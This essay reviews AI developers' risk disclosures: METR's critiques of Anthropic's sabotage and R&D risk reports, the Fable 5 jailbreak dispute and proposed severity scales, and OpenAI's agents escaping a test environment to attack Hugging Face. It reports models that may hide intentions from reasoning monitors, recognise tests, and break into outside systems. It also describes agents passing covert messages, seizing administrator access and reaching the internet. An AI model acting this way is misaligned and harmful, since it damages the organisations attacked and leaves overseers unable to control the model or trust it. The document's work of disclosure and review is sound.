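Anthropic published its first report on sabotage risk in October 2025, as practice for possible future obligations. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) asked whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, for example by sabotaging safety research or poisoning their successors' training data. They concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible".

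For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw the unredacted report, an internal review by an Anthropic team and sample data from the company's tests. It also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. To check for misrepresentation, it then interviewed an employee who had not seen the company's answers, though it had hoped to interview more. METR describes the redactions as relatively small and justified on balance. The only ones that mattered to its assessment concerned how much the models differed from each other and from an earlier model.

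METR's questions led Anthropic to revise sections of the report. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. But if training penalizes a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to keep the intentions and stop writing them down. Anthropic first told METR that it had put a negligible amount of this kind of training pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible.

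The original answer supported Anthropic's conclusion, and the company corrected it because an outsider asked a follow-up question. Nothing suggests that anyone lied, but someone who expects a reassuring answer may check it less carefully.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, largely because Opus 4's abilities were so limited. It objected that a model might hide bad goals without reasoning about it, and might recognize Anthropic's tests as tests. Anthropic dealt with many of METR's other objections before publication. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor issues and six significant ones, and the final version listed nine minor and three significant, some of them new.

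### Facts that never reached the public report

In February 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 essentially the same rating, "very low but not negligible". In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered five redacted passages. METR thought publishing them would have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, though it thought some information from one of them could be released.

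The report also left out some facts without a redaction to show readers that anything was missing. METR learned of them from some of Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. For instance, Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for incentives to seek power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them, and that people had done a basic check of those tasks and found them no more worrying than the rest.

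METR also learned how much Anthropic had changed the scale and training of its models between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. In the report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 that it was very unlikely to have dangerous goals. After seeing the details, METR thought the changes were too large for Opus 4.5's behavior to offer strong reassurance about Opus 4.6.

In one case the public report was probably too alarming. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at carrying out a suspicious side task unnoticed during ordinary work. It later told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was likely worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected flaws.

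METR had two major objections to the report. It had seen minor misbehavior that Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6 had missed, which suggested there could be more. It also thought Anthropic had very little evidence about the upper limit of what the model could do on its own. The main evidence was a small survey of Anthropic's employees, and METR doubted they would reliably notice a dangerous new ability.

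METR accepted the overall rating, and was more confident in it because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic could not have had that evidence when it decided to release the model. In early March, Anthropic sent METR a revised report. METR (2026) reviewed that too, but recommended that readers consult its review of the original.

METR's next review, in May, was harsher. It examined the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on whether a model might cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in some field. Anthropic again rated the risk very low, and again cited a survey of how people at the company used the model. METR (2026), which also had some nonpublic material, thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR added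 that Anthropic had overlooked a danger that could arise sooner, in which AI greatly speeds up AI research without fully automating it.

METR agreed with the conclusion Anthropic's risk report reached about automated R&D, but it would likely have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the release of Opus 4.6, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Anthropic then prepared changes to the section, which METR also reviewed. The updated version of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

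### From "very low" to "low"

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports. Anthropic had disclosed the break-ins at three outside companies weeks earlier. The assessment mainly covered Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", an internal model that Anthropic does not plan to release.

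Anthropic acknowledged in the public version that its monitoring did not cover all of its internal use of AI agents and that there were simple ways to disable it. It described these methods only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's review of the unredacted report. The reviewers worked from that document alone and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and the training meant to align its models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods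 would detect a higher risk.

After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In March, by contrast, METR had said that redacted information had little effect on its conclusions. Anthropic has a good reason to keep such examples secret, since they could teach a model or an attacker how to avoid detection. But the secrecy also made its monitoring look better than it was. Anthropic could probably have published a blunter overall judgment of the monitoring without explaining how to get around it.

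Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any of it, and did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes to the wording and methodology after hearing from the company, but kept all their conclusions. Five days before they published, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team nearly the same access as an employee. But METR's main criticisms concern the quality of the evidence, and only the next risk report can show whether Anthropic has improved it.

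In all of these reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion partly because the models could not do very much, or because nothing terrible had happened yet. As models become more capable, that reassurance will disappear, and developers will have to base their ratings more on the arguments about alignment and monitoring that METR found weak.

This may already be happening with automated research. In November, METR assessed the August report's section on it, with far more access than before. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026), METR again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by July 15. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further after reading a companion study by her colleagues. She thought Anthropic appeared to have passed the point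 its policy calls "dramatic acceleration", according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

That companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's work. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

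Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speedup could give other developers a "roadmap", which would increase the risks METR worries about. He also called the information commercially sensitive, so the redactions served Anthropic's interests too.

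### Other companies' reports

There is much less evidence of this kind about other developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from February 16 to March 16. METR examined the risk that AI agents working inside these companies might start to operate outside their control. It stated that, except where it noted otherwise, none of the four had redacted anything important to its conclusions. That is mildly reassuring about the redactions, but all four companies had agreed to take part, and a developer with more to hide could have declined.

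David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough", as Mowshowitz recounts in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Robinson argued that new rules and laws would not be enough without a change of culture. He had been the lead writer of the system card for Astra, which Mowshowitz considers a deeply alarming document to anyone who reads it carefully. If so, OpenAI was willing to publish bad news about a model, but publishing it did not oblige the company to act on it, and Robinson still thought the industry was careless.

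### Haste, immature science or motive?

Developers have also published a good deal of unflattering information about themselves. In the August risk report, Anthropic disclosed that between May 2025 and April 2026, its classifiers against biological weapons had not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, through which contractors use its models. About 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The Next Web considered this more serious than the change in the misalignment rating.

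The report contains other embarrassing admissions, which Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) goes through. Anthropic had directly trained a model on misaligned behavior during a production run, and had let unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources run without restrictions. It had also exposed models' written reasoning to grading pressure, the same problem METR had uncovered through its questions a year earlier.

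A company that wanted only to look safe would have left these things out, especially a few months before a planned stock offering. In a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, counts its long reports and system cards among the safety measures that have hurt it commercially. Anthropic also had a less flattering reason to disclose bad news early, the risk of investor lawsuits, but that would hardly require so much detail about how it trains its models.

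Some gaps come from haste. When Anthropic searched for break-ins by its models in July, it scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Because it wanted to disclose them quickly, it relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed some. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff found the missing set, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search found the same four incidents and no others as bad or worse.

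Anthropic's first public count was too low, partly because the company had hurried to tell the public. Anthropic itself ran the much larger search and published the correction. But it found the missing transcripts only because it was preparing to show its records to someone else.

Haste less easily explains how Anthropic described the same incidents to Congress. It wrote that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals." A technical error had connected the models to the internet, but that does not explain why they then broke into real companies' systems. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included the letter in a list of criticisms of Anthropic. The company later walked the statement back, and Amodei conceded that it could have handled the matter better.

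The science is also immature enough that evaluators can make honest errors. METR has no model to sell, yet its staff had not expected AI to speed up Anthropic's research substantially, according to Mowshowitz. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to three times. It says its researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. If they can disagree in good faith about the same data, a rating that looks too low may be an ordinary mistake.

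Most of the errors and gaps that METR found made Anthropic's models look too safe, and the flawed side-task experiment is the only clear exception. Ordinary mistakes should make models look too dangerous about as often as too safe, so this pattern fits Anthropic's incentive to make its models look safe. But it is weak evidence of bias, because METR was looking for flaws in an argument that the models are safe and was therefore more likely to find errors of this kind.

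Anthropic discovered both errors, the pressure on Opus 4's reasoning and the fourth break-in, while answering or preparing to answer an outsider, and it corrected the record both times. It behaved much like the hypothetical developer that would fix a known flaw but not pay to look for one.

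## Who decides how serious a jailbreak is?

In June 2026, Anthropic and the American government disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was, and the company's customers lost access to its newest model for almost three weeks. There was no agreed severity scale that could have settled the disagreement. Anthropic was rating a flaw in its own product, and officials gave it few details about their concerns.

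### The Fable 5 dispute

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against hacking and was meant for everyone, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defensive security work. Officials soon learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had gotten past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify flaws in ordinary software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. CNAS wrote that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken Fable 5.

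At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order barring all foreign nationals from both models. The order relied on export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, but it also applied inside the United States, even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison, whose script was checking his access every minute, lost access at 9:59 that evening. CNAS says the government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model.

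*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) reproduces much of Anthropic's response to the directive. Anthropic said the letter gave no specifics about the national security concern, and that the government had provided only "verbal evidence" of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". But Anthropic had also reviewed the report and a demonstration. It described the software flaws as few, minor and already known, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

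According to CNAS, the administration said a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported the jailbreak, and the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access to the model. An outsider cannot tell from officials' trust in their source, or from their view that Anthropic responded too slowly, how much a hacker could have gained from the jailbreak.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Many less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart. In its view, the researchers had only succeeded with requests in the safety margin, which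 are probably harmless but which Fable 5's classifiers block as a precaution.

Katie Moussouris, a security expert known for her work on bug bounties, reviewed the report at Anthropic's request and backed the company's view. She says she was not paid. In an article linked by Willison (2026), she argues that the export controls harmed American cyber defense.

Although Anthropic considers the jailbreak minor, it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which causes some inconvenience for customers. Anthropic says that CAISI, the government's testing center, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That judgment is about the safeguards in general, so CAISI could still consider this jailbreak serious.

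On June 26, the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the talks had brought "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Officials may have come to accept that the jailbreak was minor, or they may have still thought it serious but been satisfied by the new classifier and Anthropic's promises of closer cooperation.

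### What each party had at stake

Anthropic had the most obvious interest in a low rating. It lost sales while the models were offline, and a high rating would have meant that the strongest safeguards it had ever used had failed within three days. It also knew the model better than anyone else, which is the usual reason for letting developers rate flaws in their own models.

Amazon had commercial reasons both to exaggerate a flaw in Fable 5 and to keep it quiet. It develops models that compete with Anthropic's, but it is also an investor in Anthropic, and its cloud service, AWS, sells access to Fable 5, so the shutdown cost it money. An investor would usually prefer to keep a flaw quiet, which makes the report somewhat more credible, though Amazon's researchers may not have considered the company's interests at all. It would help to know whether Amazon took the report to officials itself,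 but Anthropic says only that the government "became aware" of it.

Officials had reasons to rate the jailbreak as serious. If they had ignored a warning and someone had then used Fable 5 to attack a hospital, they would have shared the blame, while Anthropic's lost sales did them little harm. They were also dealing with Anthropic on other matters. Anthropic says it had worked with the White House, the Commerce Department and security agencies since April on the approach behind a June 2 executive order on advanced AI. When the controls ended, the company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for testing and research. Some of that work had begun long before, and there is no evidence that officials exaggerated the danger to get the rest. But the power to shut down a company's main product during negotiations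 gives a government a great deal of leverage, even if officials never mention it.

### The scale that Anthropic proposed

In early July, Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking, not those related to biological weapons, for example. Its five levels are CJS-0 (informational), low, medium, high and CJS-4 (critical). A rater chooses a level by scoring the jailbreak on four axes.

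| Axis | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | Existing tools or weaker models do the same | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth: how many different hacking tasks it works on | It works on a single software flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
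| Ease of weaponization: how little effort a working attack takes | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability: how easily attackers can get the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The rater starts with capability gain. If that score is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise, the rater adds up the four scores, and the total determines the level. That level can be raised afterwards but never lowered. Anthropic gives several possible reasons for raising it, such as the model revealing a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, or the developer having no way to fix the jailbreak soon.

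According to Mitchell (2026) in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, Anthropic's examples range from CJS-0, for a database attack taken from common tutorials, to CJS-4, for a publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behavior for many hacking tasks.

Anthropic wants each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" means three, a CJS-4 jailbreak is 27 times as serious as a CJS-1, so even a one-level error matters a good deal.

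Adding the scores can hide an important difference between jailbreaks. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other axes has the same total as one that scores 1 on all four. The first could give an expert a dangerous new ability against one target, while the second gives many people a little help. A rater could separate the two by raising the level of one, but this is left to the rater's discretion.

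Anthropic illustrates its rule about capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. In two examples, someone jailbreaks an imaginary AI model that month and the model finds the flaw, which no other tool can do. The capability gain is large, so the jailbreak is severe. In a third example, someone jailbreaks a present-day model and it finds the same flaw. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0. It would still be CJS-0 if the technique were public, worked on the first try and found a hundred other old flaws, as long as ordinary scanners found those too.

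This is a sensible way to decide what to fix first, since a hacker gains nothing by jailbreaking a model to do what a free scanner does. It also means a rating can fall because other tools have caught up, even if nobody has fixed anything.

### Scoring the Amazon finding

The table below applies the scale to Amazon's finding, only as an illustration. The last column is a reconstruction of what officials might have believed if their alarm was justified.

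| Axis | Anthropic's account | An account that would justify the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, because weaker models can do the same | 3, because skilled hackers would get real help |
| Breadth | Not scored | Low, because the jailbreak is narrow |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | Low, because it takes several manual steps |
| Discoverability | Not scored | Near zero while only a few trusted people know the technique |
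| Result | CJS-0 | Above CJS-0, but probably below CJS-4 |

Both sides could accept the low scores in the last column for breadth, weaponization and discoverability. Moussouris described the researchers' process as manual and multistep. The administration described its source as a trusted partner, which suggests that few people knew the technique at first. The remaining dispute is whether the capability gain was zero. With an agreed scale, everyone would have known which evidence to ask for, though the scale would not have answered that question in June. It would also have made the shutdown harder to justify, because even a capability gain of 3 would probably not have made this jailbreak critical unless officials used their discretion to raise the level.

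The dispute probably made the jailbreak more severe, because a technique that anyone can read about gets a higher discoverability score. Anthropic outlined the technique in its public statement on June 12, and Moussouris later published more about it. Both had good reasons to explain why they thought the ban was a mistake.

Anthropic's evidence for a zero is strong but limited. Anyone with the report and access to the other models could repeat the comparison, and Amazon would be well placed to object if the results were wrong. But the comparison covers only what Fable 5 did in the report. Moussouris says the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws planted in it. Both kinds of flaw may well be easier to find than an undiscovered one in well-defended software. The same jailbreak might have helped with harder flaws that only Fable 5 could find. Anthropic says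 the technique exposed no such ability, but its comparison does not test this. A more convincing test would give harder code to both the jailbroken Fable 5 and the weaker models.

Anthropic called the whole episode, including the exploit code, routine defensive work that fell within the safety margin. However, the list of hacking activities it published with the CJS scale puts exploit development in a more dangerous category, "high-risk dual use", which Fable 5 is supposed to block. The list puts finding software flaws in that category only if other widely available models cannot easily find them, but it makes no such exception for exploit development. Anthropic could reasonably answer that a demonstration every tested model can write doesn't help anyone attack anything. Still, by Anthropic's own list, the jailbreak seems to have gotten past the safety margin in the case of the exploit code.

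### Who chooses the comparison?

A rater who wants a low score for capability gain can get one in several ways that look honest, starting with the choice of models to test. Five of the eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit were its own. Including them was fair because they were on the market, but it means a developer's earlier releases can lower the rating of a jailbreak in its latest one.

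The rater also chooses how many attempts to give the weaker models. Suppose a weaker model finds a software flaw in 3% of attempts. If testers let it try 100 times, it has a 1 – 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of finding the flaw at least once. The developer could then truthfully report that the weaker model "can find the same flaw". But a hacker using that model would have to pick the right answer out of 100, and might not recognize it. If Fable 5 found the flaw on most attempts, jailbreaking it would give the hacker a real advantage.

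Anthropic's draft addresses part of this problem by scoring a jailbreak lower for capability gain if only some of the model's outputs work and an expert has to sort them. Raters should apply the same standard to the weaker models, and should report how many attempts each model had and whether anyone told it where to look. Anthropic's announcement about the Amazon finding names the models but gives neither detail.

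A developer is normally the first to score jailbreaks of its own models. Anthropic asks researchers to submit hacking-related jailbreaks through a program on HackerOne, and its own staff review them. The ban on lowering a severity level gives those staff some protection, because a manager cannot cite special circumstances to turn a CJS-3 into a CJS-1. But the ban also shifts pressure for a lower rating onto the original scores, especially the score for capability gain, where a zero ends the process.

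The draft has no procedure for a researcher who thinks a zero is wrong. It also doesn't specify who would decide whether to raise a level, or whether anyone could raise the level of a jailbreak with no capability gain. In June, the two sides had to settle their disagreement themselves, and one of them was able to shut down the other's product.

### Should a rival's weakness lower the rating?

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to jailbreak, far less than Fable 5. If someone later jailbroke Fable 5 and got help that a jailbroken Grok could also provide, Anthropic might say that hackers had gained nothing.

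That would be a reasonable point for one company deciding what to fix first. Engineers who spend a month blocking an ability that criminals can get elsewhere for $300 may neglect a jailbreak that gives them a new one.

Rating a jailbreak by how much capability it adds beyond other available models works badly when every developer does it. Suppose four developers' models each have a jailbreak that lets a beginner write the same dangerous malware, and beginners can't get it anywhere else. Each developer compares its model with the other three, finds no capability gain and rates its own jailbreak CJS-0. Each has followed the rule, but together they have given beginners an ability that would disappear if all four fixed their models. No developer wants to fix its model first, because that would annoy its customers while the malware remained available from the others.

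Anthropic did not rely on this argument in June, since it said the other models could find the flaws without a jailbreak. But its draft compares a jailbreak with tools attackers can already use, including other AI models, and does not specify whether a rival's model counts if attackers have to jailbreak it first. The partners working on the scale would all benefit from a rule that counted such models.

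The bounty program 0DIN scores jailbreaks almost the opposite way. According to its *Jailbreak Evaluation* page, 0DIN gives each jailbreak 0 to 10 points based on how many models and companies it affects, how many subjects it works on and how dangerous the results are. A prompt that worked on all four developers' models would score higher for it. 0DIN measures the total danger from a technique, whereas Anthropic wants to know how much one model adds to the danger that already exists.

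A developer could publish two useful scores for each jailbreak, one measured against everything attackers can use now and the other assuming that rivals had fixed the same problem. Open-weight models would count as alternatives in both, since developers can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. A jailbreak with a low first score and a high second one would be a good candidate for a fix that all the companies agreed to make together.

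### Letting someone else do the rating

CNAS had published its own proposal on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. It would judge jailbreaks on four axes: universality, unlocks, diffusion and depth. Universality is close to Anthropic's breadth, but also covers jailbreaks that work in several unrelated fields. Unlocks measures how dangerous the resulting information or behavior is. Like Anthropic, CNAS puts abilities that are already available at the low end. Diffusion measures how many people can get or reproduce the jailbreak.

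Depth has no direct counterpart in Anthropic's scale. It distinguishes a jailbreak that works for a single answer from one that keeps working through a long conversation or while the model acts as an agent. CNAS says the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. The extended version could be far more useful to a hacker, because breaking into a network usually takes many steps. Anthropic's draft might capture some of this under ease of weaponization, where a jailbreak scores higher if the model does more of the work.

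CNAS does not assign points or add them up. This avoids false precision and the strange ties that addition can produce, but two people with the same facts could more easily reach different ratings.

The bigger difference is that CNAS would have the government do the rating. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce a reported jailbreak, try variants of it and test it on models from across the industry. Trying variants would help show whether the technique could do more than the original researchers had shown, a question Anthropic's comparison left open. Officials would then choose a response in proportion to the danger. They could have the company patch the jailbreak, strengthen its safeguards more broadly, limit access to people who had proved their identity or, at the extreme, cut off public access. In June, the government's first formal step led directly to a cutoff of public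 access.

In November, the companies produced a broader proposal through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls the proposal strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, though Tom's Hardware, which published the article, could not confirm that Anthropic had shaped it. Raters score a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four axes, which closely match Anthropic's. A jailbreak scores 3 for capability gain if the model performs about as well at hacking as it would with no safeguards. It scores 3 for scope if it works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without being redesigned.

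The Forum stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero may still be harmful and that companies should handle it under their usual policies. It also advises against relying on the first version yet. It is taking comments until December 21, according to Kumari in *Explained*.

An industry scale is probably better than one written by a single company, because rivals have a reason to notice when one of them rates its own jailbreaks too low. But all the companies benefit from rules that make most jailbreaks look minor. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* makes a similar criticism of Anthropic's draft, arguing that a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates will lack credibility. Its author would prefer to move the work to an independent standards group. He favors one whose AI scoring project he helped found, so he has a stake too.

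The model for these proposals is CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams have used for nearly two decades to rate ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber says CVSS gave the industry a common language, but that organizations relied on it too much when deciding what to fix. It cites research that found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The American cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing federal agencies' repair deadlines on CVSS scores. It now uses a decision process that also accounts for circumstances, such as whether attackers are already using a flaw.

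Jailbreak ratings could go wrong in the same way. A jailbreak used on a customer-service chatbot might embarrass a company, but the same technique could shut the company down if used on an agent that controls its servers. None of the four axes in Anthropic's scale covers what the model can access.

Software security also has a way to check the organizations that assign scores. NIST, the federal standards agency, compares their CVSS scores with its own. It compares each part of a score separately, such as whether an attacker needs a password, and grades each organization on how often its answers match NIST's. In NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for JPCERT/CC* (2025), Japan's computer emergency response center gets 90.7%, which puts it in the middle of three grades. The top grade requires 95%.

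JPCERT/CC coordinates responses to flaws in other organizations' software, so its result gives a rough idea of how often two raters disagree when neither is rating its own product. An independent body could make a similar comparison by scoring a sample of the jailbreaks that each AI developer had already rated. Some disagreement would be normal, but if a developer's own scores for capability gain were regularly lower than the independent ones, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

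## What did OpenAI disclose about the Hugging Face attack, and who was allowed to check?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. About 700 AI agents reached the internet from a test environment that was supposed to be sealed, and together they attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and copied four private code repositories. Nobody had asked them to do this, but OpenAI had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards for the test.

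OpenAI announced its models' role on July 21, eight days after the attack ended. Whether it should have spoken sooner depends on what its staff knew and when, and most of the evidence about that comes from OpenAI.

### The warnings before the attack

In its August 26 technical report, OpenAI traces the trouble back to May. Agents in training had started leaving each other messages in an internal system for storing software packages, a use nobody had intended. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the system for messages and also saw agents getting onto the internet without permission.

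On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and found that the agents were using the storage system to post messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the storage system and it went down. On July 5, responders found evidence that an intruder had gained administrator control of it. They took the system offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again through another weakness.

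OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at the time that the message board existed, or how much the agents' communication mattered. So some employees had seen parts of the problem, but the people with the most authority to act on it had not connected those parts.

On June 27, the on-call staff were in effect rating the severity of a misalignment incident. Stopping the test would have meant losing research time, and at that point the agents had harmed nobody outside the company. There is no evidence that anyone pressed the staff to let the test run, but they seem to have treated continuing as the default. OpenAI has since reversed this. When an alert reaches its safety, security and research teams, they should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

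OpenAI had also chosen to concentrate its monitoring software, which checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, on internal coding work rather than on research tests like ExploitGym. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. If so, the company could have prevented the attack with a method it already used elsewhere. Even an innocent failure to notice an attack can result from an earlier decision to monitor too little.

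### Nine days of not knowing, one day of not telling

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems on July 11 and lost access on July 13. Hugging Face announced on July 16, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that an autonomous system of AI agents had attacked it. The company did not know which model was behind the attack, and had reported the attack to law enforcement.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. (OpenAI's report gives this date, but *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists the contact under July 16.) On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about agents tampering with the company's own systems, but nobody yet connected this to Hugging Face.

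The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced, Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI told the public a day later.

By this account, ten days passed between the break-in and the announcement, mostly because OpenAI did not notice for nine days that its models were responsible. Hugging Face took part in the conversations and could have contradicted the account if it were false. It would also be an embarrassing account to invent, since it has OpenAI asking the company its models had attacked whether anything of OpenAI's was affected.

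The quick announcement is weaker evidence of candor. Hugging Face had the server name and had called in the police, so OpenAI could not have expected to keep its role secret for long.

The same cannot be said of the rest of the story, which took much longer to come out.

| Event | When OpenAI's staff noticed | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Agents leave each other messages | About May 26 | August 5 |
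| On-call staff let a suspicious test continue | June 27 | August 26 |
| Agents gain administrator control of the storage system | July 5 | August 5 |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | July 20 | July 21 |
| Agents take over one of OpenAI's own research clusters | July 19–20 | August 5 |

Before July 20, OpenAI had an ordinary reason not to disclose most of these events, since companies do not announce every fault in their internal systems. It did report the weakness it found in the storage software to the vendor. After July 20, however, these events were part of the explanation for an attack on another company.

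In its July 21 announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had moved through its research environment until they reached the internet. It did not mention the message board, the earlier warnings or the takeover of the cluster. Yet according to its later report, responders had spent the first hours of July 20 shutting down 311 repositories that agents used for messages and deleting 22 administrator accounts that models had created. OpenAI may have understood only later what some of those repositories were for, but its responders probably knew much that the announcement left out.

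OpenAI had decent reasons to withhold some details. The vendor had not yet fixed all the weaknesses, and OpenAI's findings were still changing. It called them preliminary, promised more, and within a week had to clarify that a model it had described as "pre-release" was a research prototype it never intended to release. But OpenAI could have disclosed, without helping any attacker, that staff had seen warnings in May and June.

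Some of what OpenAI said in July was accurate but narrow. On July 28, it said that no models planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. A month later, it disclosed that on July 19 a model from the same family as Astra, its next planned release, had regained administrator access to the storage system, using material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI describes this as a distinct model that had different training in its final stages and that it does not intend to release. Both statements can be true, but the July one gave readers no reason to suspect that a model related to OpenAI's next release had taken part in the attacks on the company's own systems.

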